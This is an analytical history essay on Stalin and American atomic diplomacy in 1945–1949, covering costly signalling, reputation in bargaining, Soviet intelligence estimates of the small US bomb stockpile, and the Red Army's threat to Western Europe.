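The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He distinguished signals, which a state can send whether or not it means them, from indices, which observers believe because they are hard to fake. Snyder writes in *Robert Jervis* that an index is too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Scholars now mostly speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

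Stalin's remark to Alexander Werth about weak nerves did not show that he was unafraid, because a terrified leader could have written it just as easily. His manner at Potsdam is harder to judge. Most people control their expressions badly, so observers tend to treat a face as reliable evidence of feeling, and Churchill was watching Stalin's face closely. A pose of indifference works best on an observer who thinks he is seeing an involuntary reaction.

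Letting a conference fail is better evidence of steadiness than a calm face, because a frightened government would worry about what the other side might do next and be tempted to settle. Stalin told Molotov privately that the Soviet Union would lose nothing if the London talks collapsed. Letting them collapse could still be persuasive evidence of steadiness, as long as a frightened government would have thought it too risky.

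In the model, a refusal lowers the threatener's estimate that the target is frightened by a good deal. If 40% of targets are frightened, and frightened targets refuse 20% of the time and steady ones 90%, then 8 frightened and 54 steady targets out of every 100 refuse. After a refusal, the threatener should put the chance that its target is frightened at 8 in 62, or 13%. The chance that its next threat will succeed halves to 19%. This effect may reinforce itself. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes how a government that comes to think its rival is firmer may become less firm itself, which encourages the rival further.

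In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) asked how a bargainer can bind himself to a position, in settings from wage talks to massive retaliation. In one example, a man hopes to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher, so the buyer makes a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more.

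Stalin had fewer ways to bind himself than an elected leader. Schelling notes that negotiators often stir up public opinion at home so that they visibly cannot retreat. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls this tying hands, and it works only if people at home will punish a leader who backs down. Nobody in Moscow could punish Stalin. Fearon's other method is sinking costs, which means paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. The Soviet Union was sinking enormous costs into its atomic project, but in secret, so the Americans could learn nothing about Soviet resolve from them.

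Molotov's strict orders might also have served as a commitment. According to Schelling, an agent who cannot change his instructions is hard to pressure, provided the other side knows about them. But the Americans evidently thought Molotov's instructions were somewhat flexible, since Truman bypassed him and appealed to Stalin.

Schelling's account of agendas fits Molotov better. Someone making an extortionate threat needs an ordinary negotiation to attach it to, so the target can protect itself by refusing to discuss the subject. Molotov kept the bomb out of the formal sessions in London, so although Byrnes could hope that everyone was thinking about it, he had no agenda item under which to raise it.

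Even a frightened government may learn to refuse demands if it knows that others are watching. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) studied this with players at Princeton. Each defender faced four or eight challengers in turn. The challengers knew that one defender in three did better by fighting. The other defenders earned 160 if they let a challenger in and 70 if they fought. In theory, these weaker defenders should still often fight early challengers to scare off later ones, so challengers should learn little from an early fight. In the experiment, defenders fought early challengers less often than the theory predicts and later ones more often. An early fight was therefore probably better evidence of firmness than the theory predicts, at least among students playing for small sums.

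### Whether one concession leads to another

Players in the same experiment were significantly more likely to challenge a defender they had seen back down. The bargaining model gives a similar result. When 30% of targets are frightened, a first threat is not quite worth making. But if the threatener makes one anyway and the target yields, the probability that the target is frightened rises to 24 in 31. The chance that it will yield again is then 0.64, about double the chance that it would yield the first time, so a second threat is well worth making.

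Schelling makes the same point about bargaining in general: a concession brings the two sides closer, but it also changes the opponent's estimate of how firm the conceding side is. This matters most when the same people will negotiate again on other subjects. The foreign ministers were in that position because they still had to settle Germany and Japan after Romania and Bulgaria.

Political scientists disagree about how well the argument holds between real governments. Jonathan Mercer thinks leaders attribute a rival's retreat to the circumstances of the crisis, and so do not expect another. Daryl Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders in the 1930s, or American ones in the Cold War, predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American conduct in less important places. This counts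 slightly against Holloway's argument, because leaders who did not judge the Americans this way had less reason to think the Americans were judging them that way. But Hopf studied a later generation of leaders than Stalin's.

*Revisiting Reputation* (2015) argues against these critics that, by the time a crisis begins, leaders have already absorbed a rival's past behaviour into their view of what the rival cares about, so they have no need to mention it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's behaviour over Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. He was wrong, but he had used past behaviour to predict a rival's response, which the critics say leaders do not do.

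The paper's statistical tests support this. Countries that had backed down were more likely to face a new dispute, even from states that had only watched and even after a change of leader. The link was less certain when the new dispute was about a different kind of issue. War on the Rocks mentions a parallel in civil conflict, where governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm.

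Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, raises the opposite possibility. A state that has just retreated may be especially determined not to do it again. In 1975, soon after the American defeat in Vietnam, the Ford administration was anxious to use force to free the *Mayaguez*, a container ship that Cambodia had seized. A rival who understands this will be more careful after a concession. Jervis did not know which reaction was more common, or when to expect each. He also suspected that a state with a reputation for weak resolve cannot change it with words alone, and has to run an obviously high risk or fight a damaging conflict. If so, Stalin had good reason to avoid getting such a reputation.

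Events in 1945 are consistent with Stalin's view but do not prove it. In *Cold War Origins*, a review of Gar Alperovitz's book on atomic diplomacy, Gill describes a new Soviet willingness to yield after Hiroshima. The postponed Bulgarian election would be an example. The Americans nevertheless kept pressing over Romania and Bulgaria until the London talks broke down. But Truman had made the same complaints about Eastern Europe at Potsdam, before any Soviet concession could have encouraged him.

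This evidence does not support so strict a rule as never conceding anything. Byrnes would have learned something about Bulgaria from a Soviet retreat over Romania, but probably much less about Japan. Schelling advises a bargainer who needs to give way to find an excuse, preferably one that the opponent believes, so that he does not appear to be capitulating. Even then, the opponent may draw his own conclusions, as Byrnes did about the Soviet concessions of late 1946.

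### When the threatener tries harder

Hiding fear may also provoke the threatener, who may decide that the target has not understood the threat and then threaten more forcefully or demonstrate the weapon. American officials could mistake Stalin's show of indifference for a failure to understand, as Truman and Charles Bohlen both did in 1945.

In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, a move Holloway calls the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in these years. The aircraft could not carry atomic bombs without modification, but they were the type that had bombed Hiroshima. The deployment was a stronger signal, but it does not prove that Soviet calmness provoked it, because Truman was responding to a blockade.

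The reply to this objection is that a louder threat does the threatener more harm if it fails. An ultimatum in front of allies and newspapers is much harder to drop than a hint at a reception. Suppose that the loss from a failed threat, c, rises from 5 to 15, while the gain from a successful one, V, stays at 10. The threat is then worth making only if its chance of success is above 15/25, or 60%. If 30% of targets are frightened and the louder threat makes all of them yield, the chance of success is only 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, where the 0.07 comes from unfrightened targets who yield anyway. A threatener who makes this calculation will stop at hints. Showing fear would not make the target safer either, because the threatener would then have good reason to repeat a threat that had worked.

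A target can also show that it understands the danger, as Stalin did when he admitted to Werth that the American monopoly was a threat. The Americans then had less to gain from demonstrating the bomb to him, since he plainly knew what it was.

All this assumes that the threatener weighs the consequences and is still free to stop. In Tingley and Walter's cheap-talk experiment, players became more eager to fight after issuing threats, so a real threatener may be less ready to drop a refused threat than the one in the model. Trager adds that wars can start because resolved states choose not to reveal their intentions, even when revealing them would have kept the peace. A government that hides how seriously it takes a threat may also hide the point at which it would fight.

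Schelling argued that looking obstinate or uncomprehending helps only before the other side has committed itself to a threat. After that, both sides lose if the threat is carried out. Molotov was already joking about the bomb in September 1945, when Byrnes could still laugh off anything he had said about it.

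## What Soviet intelligence knew about the number of bombs

The United States had nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and thirteen a year later, and it would have needed days to get any of them ready. If Stalin knew this, it would explain some of his calm. The evidence supports only the claim that Soviet intelligence could work out an upper limit, which in the early years was several times too high. Writers on the period often go further and say that Stalin knew how few bombs there were, sometimes to the exact number.

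### Counting the bombs

The stockpile was the number of bombs the United States had available, assembled or as components. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official totals. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, gives higher numbers. A third set, in Carnegie Quarterly's article on David Holloway's book, lists 9 bombs for 1946, 13 for 1947 and 56 for 1948.

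| Year | Official total | Built | Retired | Explosive power, in thousands of tons of TNT | NRDC total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4,190 | 235 |

Each number in the NRDC column is the average of two neighbouring official totals, rounded up where necessary, rather than an independent estimate. For example, 11 is halfway between 9 and 13, and 110 is halfway between 50 and 170. The pattern continues through the 1950s. The two columns almost certainly differ because they count warheads at different dates. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, gives 13 warheads for the end of June 1947, so the official totals seem to be for the middle of the year. The Department of Energy also dates its later totals to the end of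 the fiscal year, which in the 1940s fell on 30 June. The NRDC evidently wanted totals for the end of December, so it averaged the mid-year totals on either side.

Carnegie Quarterly's figure of 56 can also be derived from the official figures. The 13 bombs of 1947 plus the 43 built over the following year make 56, and somebody probably forgot to subtract the six retired, which would have left the official 50.

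The date of a count matters most for 1948, when the American stockpile was growing fast. The United States had about 50 bombs when the Soviet blockade of Berlin began that June, and perhaps twice as many by the end of the year.

### Parts, crews and aircraft

None of these bombs was kept ready to load. Most were of the Fat Man type, the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002) explains why nobody could assemble one far in advance. The batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days, which meant removing the bomb's outer casing. The plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the explosives around it within hours, so crews had to put it in last. The initiator, which released neutrons to start the chain reaction, contained polonium, half of which decayed in about four months. Early on, a team of scientific experts needed a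 week to assemble one bomb.

According to Norris and colleagues, shortages of initiators and cast explosives also held up bomb production after the war, and acceptable new castings became available only in April 1947.

The scientists who had assembled the wartime bombs were going home. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned in August 1946 that in an emergency, making the parts for a bomb would take less time than gathering and training a crew to assemble them. That month the Army activated a special battalion at Sandia Base in New Mexico. None of its young officers had studied atomic energy. By the end of the year they had assembled a Fat Man bomb and loaded it into a B-29.

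In November 1947 they held their first full rehearsal. They flew six partly assembled bombs and a portable assembly building by a roundabout route to an airfield in Utah, finished assembling the bombs there and handed them to the bomber crews. One crew dropped its bomb, without a plutonium core, on a test range in California, and the conventional explosives went off at the right height. But when the armed forces asked for custody of the stockpile that December, they conceded that they did not yet have enough trained staff to take it, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*.

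The B-29 could not fly from the American mainland to the Soviet Union and back, so an attack would have had to start from overseas bases. An article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates that the bombers would have needed five or six days to leave their base at Roswell, collect their bombs and reach a forward airfield. It counts 60 modified bombers in late 1948, while another article on the site counts more than 120 aircraft by January 1949, along with six assembly teams. The two articles are probably counting different things, since the air force can hardly have doubled its atomic fleet in a few weeks, but they agree that the fleet was small.

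### A number that few Americans knew

On 3 April 1947 David Lilienthal, chairman of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and his fellow commissioners briefed Truman at the White House. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes the meeting. Truman began reading a short report, which stated that the supply of bombs was very small but left the number blank. Lilienthal told him the number, which was probably seven, counting only bombs with a complete set of parts. Truman was visibly shocked. He read on and learned that none of the bombs was assembled and that the civilian teams who used to assemble them no longer existed.

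Two weeks later Truman approved a second paper with the numbers left blank. He asked Lilienthal to write them in by hand and keep the document at the Commission, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

Congress knew less. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Commission, chaired the congressional committee that oversaw it in 1949. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he asked in a speech that year whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the commissioners, some high-ranking officers and a few others knew the number.

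Because of this secrecy, Truman, who would have had to authorise any atomic threat, did not know for almost two years how few bombs the United States had. The small stockpile could therefore do little to restrain him before April 1947. It could still have made Stalin less afraid, but only if he found out about it.

To learn the exact number of bombs, a spy would have had to reach one of the few people who had heard it or seen it written down. Klaus Fuchs and Donald Maclean, the two agents whom writers usually credit with reporting it, were not among those few.

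### Fuchs and the output of bomb material

Fuchs was a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team from 1944 until June 1946. He is best known for telling Moscow how the bomb worked, but he also reported how much bomb material the Americans were making. Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior Soviet intelligence officer, gave the figures in his memoir *Special Tasks* (1994) as 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and 20 kilograms of plutonium a month.

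A monthly output gives a ceiling on the number of bombs, because nobody can build more bombs than there is material to fill them:

maximum number of bombs = (monthly output × number of months) ÷ material in each bomb

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium and the Hiroshima bomb about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Twenty kilograms of plutonium would therefore fill 3.2 bombs and 100 kilograms of uranium 1.6, which makes 4.8 bombs a month. If a Soviet analyst had started counting in October 1945 and assumed that nothing changed, he would have got these results:

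| Middle of | Months of production | Ceiling from 1945 rates | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 43 | 9 |
| 1947 | 21 | 101 | 13 |
| 1948 | 33 | 158 | 50 |
| 1949 | 45 | 216 | 170 |
| 1950 | 57 | 274 | 299 |

The ceiling was almost five times too high in 1946 and almost eight times too high in 1947, mainly because of problems at Hanford, in Washington state, where three reactors made the plutonium. According to Hewlett and Duncan, running the reactors hard in 1945 had made their graphite swell and bend the tubes that held the uranium. The Army shut down the oldest reactor early in 1946 and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last. By early 1947 Hanford was producing plutonium at a fraction of its wartime rate.

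The plants that made uranium-235 were running very well, but the Americans had no good way to use the material. The only weapon that had used it, the Hiroshima design, was extremely wasteful. Cores that combined uranium with plutonium entered the stockpile only at the end of 1947.

Fuchs could have reported some of these troubles if he had not returned to Britain in the summer of 1946. He continued to help Soviet intelligence from there, but he could no longer observe the American programme directly. By then, the American authorities had also told the British that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented the exchange of technical information.

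By 1950 the supposed ceiling, previously too high, was lower than the true number of bombs. Tests in the Pacific in April and May 1948 had proved a design that got 75 per cent more explosive power from the same amount of material, and in March 1949 the Americans began building the first mass-produced bomb. Such a ceiling holds only while output and bomb design stay the same, and an analyst with old figures could not have known when it had stopped being reliable.

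This arithmetic makes it hard to accept Carnegie Quarterly's statement that, thanks to Fuchs, the Soviets knew of nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Fuchs was in England in 1947 and 1948. The figure of fifty-six also looks like a mistake someone made later when using American records, and a spy is unlikely to have made the same mistake in 1948. Carnegie Quarterly probably took the true numbers from later research and assumed that Fuchs had reported them.

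### Maclean and the uranium supply

Maclean was a British diplomat and one of a group of Soviet agents who had studied at Cambridge. He served at the embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. In 1947 he became the British secretary of the committee that coordinated atomic affairs between the United States, Britain and Canada. He also had a pass that let him walk around the Atomic Energy Commission's headquarters without an escort.

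His position was less useful for counting bombs than it sounds, because by 1947 the three governments shared little beyond uranium ore. Most of the ore came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo. In 1946 the British had insisted on taking half of that year's remaining deliveries, although they had no immediate use for the ore and the Americans feared having to shut down plants. In April 1947 the secretary of war mentioned at the White House that the British felt cheated of information, but neither Truman nor his advisers thought the United States owed them any.

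In the 1950s, American officials tried to assess the damage Maclean had done. The Atomic Energy Commission concluded that he had had access to estimates of uranium supplies and needs, some of them top secret. Military assessors assumed that everything he had seen of the three countries' atomic planning had reached Moscow. Both based their judgments on his access because neither had his reports to Moscow. Estimates of ore supplies also did not directly show how many bombs there were.

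Ore supplies put an even looser upper limit on the number of bombs than the output of finished bomb material does. In early 1947 the Commission expected 3,125 tons of uranium oxide over the coming year. That much oxide contains roughly 19 tons of uranium-235, enough in principle for well over 200 bombs of the Hiroshima type. The stockpile grew by 37 bombs between mid-1947 and mid-1948.

Maclean could more usefully have passed on the Americans' anxiety about their uranium supply. The upper levels of the Congo mine were running out, and the owners might have to close it for a year to sink a new shaft. Moscow would have learned from such reports that the Americans were having trouble expanding their arsenal, but not how large it was.

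### Sudoplatov's account

Sudoplatov claimed that Moscow used Fuchs's production figures to calculate how many bombs the Americans had. He said the number showed that the United States was not ready for an atomic war in the late 1940s, and that this let Stalin confront the West with more confidence.

The reasoning was sounder than the inaccurate ceiling suggests. American planners estimated that they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to Abrahamson. Even the inflated ceiling for 1947 was only a quarter of that. A Soviet analyst could have overestimated the stockpile by a factor of eight and still correctly concluded that it was too small to win a war.

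But Sudoplatov is a poor witness. He was in his eighties when the book appeared, almost half a century after the events. Its most sensational claim was that the physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. Historians found no documents to support this, and the FBI said it had no credible evidence for it. Sudoplatov also ran the department that handled atomic intelligence for only about a year, from September 1945. He could have known what Fuchs had reported up to then, but was much less likely to know how Stalin took such reports in 1947 or 1948.

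He also had a motive to exaggerate. If his department's figures had given Stalin the confidence to stand up to the Americans, his officers had helped shape the Cold War as well as the Soviet bomb.

### From the agent's report to Stalin's opinion

Evidence that an agent sent a figure does not prove that Stalin saw it or believed it. During the war, atomic intelligence had sometimes failed to reach him or been disbelieved.

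In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Moscow did nothing with it. The neglect is understandable, since the German army was advancing on the capital, but Beria also thought the material from the Cambridge agents, Maclean among them, was so good that it might be a trap. In a letter quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, a Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work that had no future.

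In 1945 Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb around 10 July and, if it worked, to use it on Japan. The test took place on 16 July. Despite this warning, Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to order his crash programme.

Hiroshima must have removed most of Beria's doubts about whether the bomb was real, but Stalin remained wary. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* says that when Stalin met Kurchatov in January 1946, he told Kurchatov to check the spies' information himself in case the enemy had planted some of it. This is not a strong source, because it also says Andrei Sakharov helped direct Soviet radar research in 1945, when he was a graduate student. But the instruction fits what other sources report about Beria.

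Kurchatov could check a stolen design by calculation and experiment, but he had no way to check a report of how many bombs the Americans kept in New Mexico. Moscow could only compare agents' reports and ask who would gain from a lie. The Americans had an obvious reason to make their arsenal look bigger than it was, which should have made a low figure more believable. But a suspicious man could have wondered whether the Americans were using a low figure to tempt him into a war he would lose.

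Carnegie Quarterly quotes no document in which Stalin mentions the number of American bombs. He told Werth that atomic bombs could not decide a war. If he meant that there were too few of them, he could hardly have said so openly without drawing attention to his sources.

Stalin's spending is better evidence of what he believed. According to Holloway, the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the country's western regions, yet by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the atomic project in some capacity. Kurchatov had orders to spare no expense. Stalin might have done this for prestige, as Radchenko's argument would imply. But if he was relying on the Americans having few bombs, he clearly did not expect their stockpile to stay small.

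The most defensible claim about what Stalin knew is that he had good reason to think the American stockpile was small. Soviet intelligence had American production figures from 1945, and Soviet physicists knew from their own work how hard bomb material was to make. It has not been proved that anyone used this information to estimate the number of bombs and gave the estimate to Stalin.

### What a small stockpile does to a threat

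A threatened country has to weigh what it would lose by yielding against the damage it can expect if it refuses. With atomic bombs, the expected damage depends on the number in the stockpile, the share that would reach their targets, and the chance of an attack. If, to use invented figures, half the bombs would get through and the chance of an attack is one in ten, the country should expect an average of 0.45 bombs to hit it in 1946, 0.65 in 1947, 2.5 in 1948 and 8.5 in 1949. If those two inputs stay fixed, the expected damage grows in proportion to the stockpile.

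If a government would change its policy on Romania only to avoid an expected loss of more than one city, it should have refused in 1946 and 1947 and given in from 1948. In the earlier sum, p, the chance that the target yields, was low at first. An American who knew the true number of bombs, and thought Stalin knew it too, would have seen little value in an ultimatum.

A small stockpile would probably also have made an attack less likely, because once the Americans had dropped their nine or thirteen bombs, they would have faced a long war without any. That prospect would have deterred them less as the stockpile grew, so the expected damage may have risen faster than the number of bombs.

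All of this depends on what Moscow believed. If it took the ceiling of 101 bombs for the true number in 1947, it should have expected about five bombs on its cities, and the threat would have looked almost eight times worse than it was. The same estimate could both calm and worry Stalin, because a hundred bombs would not defeat the Soviet Union but could do it terrible harm. His conduct suggests a similar mixture of calm and worry.

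Stalin may also have been willing to lose far more than one city. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 100,000 people. Nine such attacks would have killed fewer than a million, about a thirtieth of the Soviet dead in the war that had just ended. A government that had kept fighting through that war would probably not have abandoned Eastern Europe for fear of nine bombs, even if the Americans had published the number. Soviet armies were also within reach of Western Europe, and the Americans could not have relied on nine bombs to stop them.

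The American stockpile did not stay reassuringly small. Between mid-1947 and mid-1949 the number of bombs grew thirteenfold and their combined explosive power sixteenfold. During the last year of the monopoly the Americans built about ten bombs a month, more than their whole stockpile in mid-1946. The numbers of trained crews and modified aircraft also grew, so a larger share of the bombs could have reached their targets. Maclean left Washington in 1948, and Fuchs's figures from Los Alamos were years out of date.

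## The Red Army and Western Europe as a counter-hostage

The Soviet Union had little ability to strike the United States in response to an atomic attack. During the war its factories built more than 36,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft but only 79 four-engined long-range bombers, according to the aviation historian Von Hardesty in the Naval Historical Center's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991). But an American president who ordered an atomic attack risked losing Western Europe, which the Red Army could occupy in response.

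Western Europe could serve as a counter-hostage only if the Americans valued it and the Red Army could take it even after an atomic attack. The Americans also had to believe that the Red Army would leave Western Europe alone if they did not attack. If they expected an invasion either way, the threat of one would give them no reason to hold back.

A short sum shows how the conditions fit together. Let H be what the Americans would lose if the Soviet Union took Western Europe. Let a be the chance that the Red Army would take it after an American attack, and b the chance that it would do so without one. The risk to Europe then makes an attack more costly for the Americans by

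(a − b)H

If H is 100, a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the extra loss is 70. If bombing could halt most Soviet advances, so that a fell to 0.3, the extra loss would be only 20. It would also be 20 if a stayed at 0.8 but b rose to 0.6 because the Americans thought Stalin would probably invade anyway. The hostage was thus more useful to Stalin if the Americans feared Soviet strength, but less useful if they expected him to invade regardless of what they did.

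### What the United States stood to lose

American officials valued Western Europe mainly for the power its industry could give whoever controlled it. According to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (2019), they ranked it with Japan and the Middle East among the regions most important to American security. In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, the National Security Council paper that set out general policy toward the Soviet Union. It argued that if the Soviet Union seized these areas, it would eventually become strong enough to threaten the United States itself. George Marshall, who replaced Byrnes as secretary of state in January 1947, thought Soviet domination of all Germany would be the greatest threat to every Western nation. Many people also feared that if the Soviets ran Europe, the United States would have to arm so heavily that its free institutions would suffer.

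The make-up of the Bulgarian government mattered far less than the fate of Western Europe. The earlier bargaining model put the gain from a successful threat at 10, and an H of 100 for the whole of Western Europe is, if anything, too low. A president who took the risk to Europe seriously would not have started an atomic war over the Balkans, even if he had been confident of eventually winning it.

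As a hostage, Western Europe restrained the Americans less than it might have, because they had helped to liberate it from one occupier and thought they could do it again. The people of France and the Netherlands, however, would have found little comfort in a second liberation.

### Counting Soviet divisions

The Soviet army shrank from 590 divisions to 158 between 1945 and 1948, according to David Isby, a military analyst who spoke at the same Naval Historical Center colloquium as Hardesty. More than eight and a half million people left the forces and 2,874,000 remained, a figure Isby took from a 1987 Soviet military history. Edward Marolda, who opened the colloquium, spoke of over 4 million under Stalin, but he may have meant the larger forces of the early 1950s.

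Western governments estimated that the army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within thirty days of mobilising. The difference between 175 and 158 is small, so later debate has been more about what each division could do than about how many there were. Most were also far from France. Avey puts 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and 135 to 140 inside the Soviet Union.

The Western powers had few troops to stop a Soviet attack. In 1948 the United States had 114,550 soldiers and airmen in Germany, including the equivalent of two combat divisions, which were busy with the occupation. It could call on ten more divisions around the world. In March 1949 the British estimated that all the Western powers together could field ten divisions and a few brigades against a Soviet attack.

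The armies of the Soviet Union's East European allies are harder to count. Avey credits them with 90 to 100 divisions, less capable than the Soviet ones. But Ismay, in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*, gives a total of about 80 for 1954, almost double the number in 1947. That implies only a little over 40 in 1947, so Avey's figure looks too high for the late 1940s. Moscow could hardly have relied on all of them anyway, since Communists were still fighting a civil war in Poland.

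### Churchill's 200 divisions and Stalin's 60

In October 1946 Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, alleged that the Soviet Union had about 200 divisions on a war footing in occupied Europe. A few days later Stalin answered written questions from Hugh Baillie, president of the American news agency United Press. In *Replies to Questions put by Mr. Hugh Baillie* (1946), Stalin put the number of Soviet divisions in Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria, Romania and Poland at 60. He said most were below full strength, and that 40 would remain in two months, after the last stage of demobilisation. The other English version, the Wilson Center's *Answers to the Questions of Mr. H. Bailey* (1946), has the same figures.

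In Britain, The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1946) noted that the interview had come just after Churchill's allegation, and recommended keeping an open mind about the 60 divisions.

Later evidence supports Stalin's figure better than Churchill's. If 40 divisions remained at the end of 1946, a modest further reduction would leave the 30 to 35 that Avey gives for the late 1940s, or the 29 that Isby found in Soviet sources. Western governments soon estimated that the entire Soviet army, including the troops in Siberia, had fewer divisions than Churchill's 200. In 1945 Churchill had warned that the Western armies would soon melt away while Russia might choose to keep two or three hundred divisions on active service. Part of his 1946 allegation may have been this forecast restated as fact.

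Stalin played down Soviet military strength, which is surprising if he was holding Europe hostage, since such a threat usually depends on being seen. Churchill had just publicly claimed that the Red Army in Europe was more than three times its actual strength. Stalin could have let the claim stand and left people to worry, but he corrected it in his answers to Baillie. He also told Baillie that the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb. Asked what the Soviet government thought of American warships in the Mediterranean, he answered, "Indifferent." On the bomb's value in war, he referred Baillie to what he had told Alexander Werth a month earlier.

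In terms of the sum, these answers could still fit a policy of holding a hostage, because sixty divisions, or even forty, were enough to keep a high, and a public promise to send soldiers home might lower b. But nothing in the interview suggests that Stalin reasoned this way. He was presenting the Soviet Union as peaceful and Churchill as a warmonger, and a smaller army suited that purpose.

### How strong the divisions were

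The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) that Western governments had greatly exaggerated the danger. Many of the 175 divisions were far below full strength, and about half of the army's transport was still horse-drawn in 1950. Soldiers in Eastern Europe were busy with policing, reconstruction and the removal of German factories. The railways that would have carried reinforcements were in poor repair. Evangelista doubted that such an army could have conquered Western Europe quickly.

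Some of this fits what people on both sides said. Stalin had told Baillie that most of his divisions in Europe were undermanned. Ismay, who had no wish to play down the danger, said the Soviet army stayed at about 175 divisions from 1947 to 1954 while its mobility and firepower greatly increased. Its rifle divisions had become motorised by 1954, which implies that many had not been in 1947.

The replies to Evangelista concern equipment and speed of mobilisation. Phillip Karber and Jerald Combs, whom Avey quotes, point out that the 175 peacetime divisions kept much of the armament of a wartime force of about 500. An undermanned division could also fill its ranks quickly, perhaps in as little as five days. Isby adds that many wartime divisions had become regiments within other divisions and could become divisions again on mobilisation, so counting divisions could understate the army's size.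 The historian Victor Gobarev concluded that Soviet forces in Germany, and in Europe as a whole, were considerably superior to Western forces at the time of the Berlin blockade. Avey accepts that some American estimates were too high, but not so high that Western Europe was in fact defensible.

In 1948, American intelligence officers rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, and a Soviet mechanised division at two thirds that of an American armoured division. The table applies those fractions to the Soviet troops already in Eastern Europe and to the force that a 1946 American army study projected the Soviet Union could mobilise against Europe in 1948. For comparison, the Western powers had about ten divisions.

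| Soviet force | Divisions | Equivalent in American divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Already in Eastern Europe | 30–35 | 15–23 |
| After 5 days of mobilisation | 84 | 42–56 |
| After 30 days of mobilisation | 270 | 135–180 |

The Soviet troops already in place would have been no stronger than the ten Western divisions only if each Soviet division was worth about a third of a Western one or less. That is not far below the American rating, and it may well have been true of some Soviet divisions if Evangelista is right about the horses and the missing men. A sudden attack by those troops alone could have been a fairly even fight.

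After five days of mobilisation, the two sides would have been equal even if a Soviet division were worth only about an eighth of a Western one. Evangelista's evidence does not show that Soviet divisions were that weak. He could fairly reply that the figure of 84 is an American guess and assumes that the railways would keep working. Even so, the Red Army could very probably have taken most of Western Europe if it had spent some weeks preparing.

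### American plans to leave and come back

American planners had fewer doubts about the Red Army than Evangelista did. NSC 20/4 said it could overrun all of continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Other estimates put the time at as little as two months. The war plans of 1946 to 1949 therefore began with a retreat. According to Avey, American and British troops would withdraw to Great Britain and the Cairo-Suez area, and might try to hold Italy and Spain.

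By the summer of 1946 the planners assumed that the first major effort against the Soviet Union would be an air attack, probably with atomic bombs. The bombing would be slow and would not win the war by itself. Meanwhile the United States would raise a large army, as it had after Pearl Harbor, and either retake Europe or threaten Russia directly.

The plans show that American officers believed the Red Army could take Western Europe. They also show that the Americans expected to lose the continent in a general war whether or not they used atomic bombs. Europe was therefore of little use as a hostage once such a war had begun, because a and b in the sum were about equal and the Americans had almost no reason to hold back.

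The size of the Soviet army gave the Americans a reason to use the bomb. The historian Steven Ross, whom Avey quotes, writes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, felt they had no choice but to rely heavily on atomic weapons. They had no other way to counter so many divisions. In September 1948 Truman approved NSC 30, which required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war. According to James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, Truman said he prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but would do so if necessary.

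Avey bases his account of Soviet policy on the idea that a country with a strong army but no atomic bomb has to be careful not to start a war, because its army gives an opponent much to gain from using atomic weapons. The Red Army could make Washington reluctant to begin a war and also make Moscow afraid of one. Stalin could use Western Europe to discourage an American attack, but he could not safely threaten to seize it to win other disputes.

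### The Harmon report

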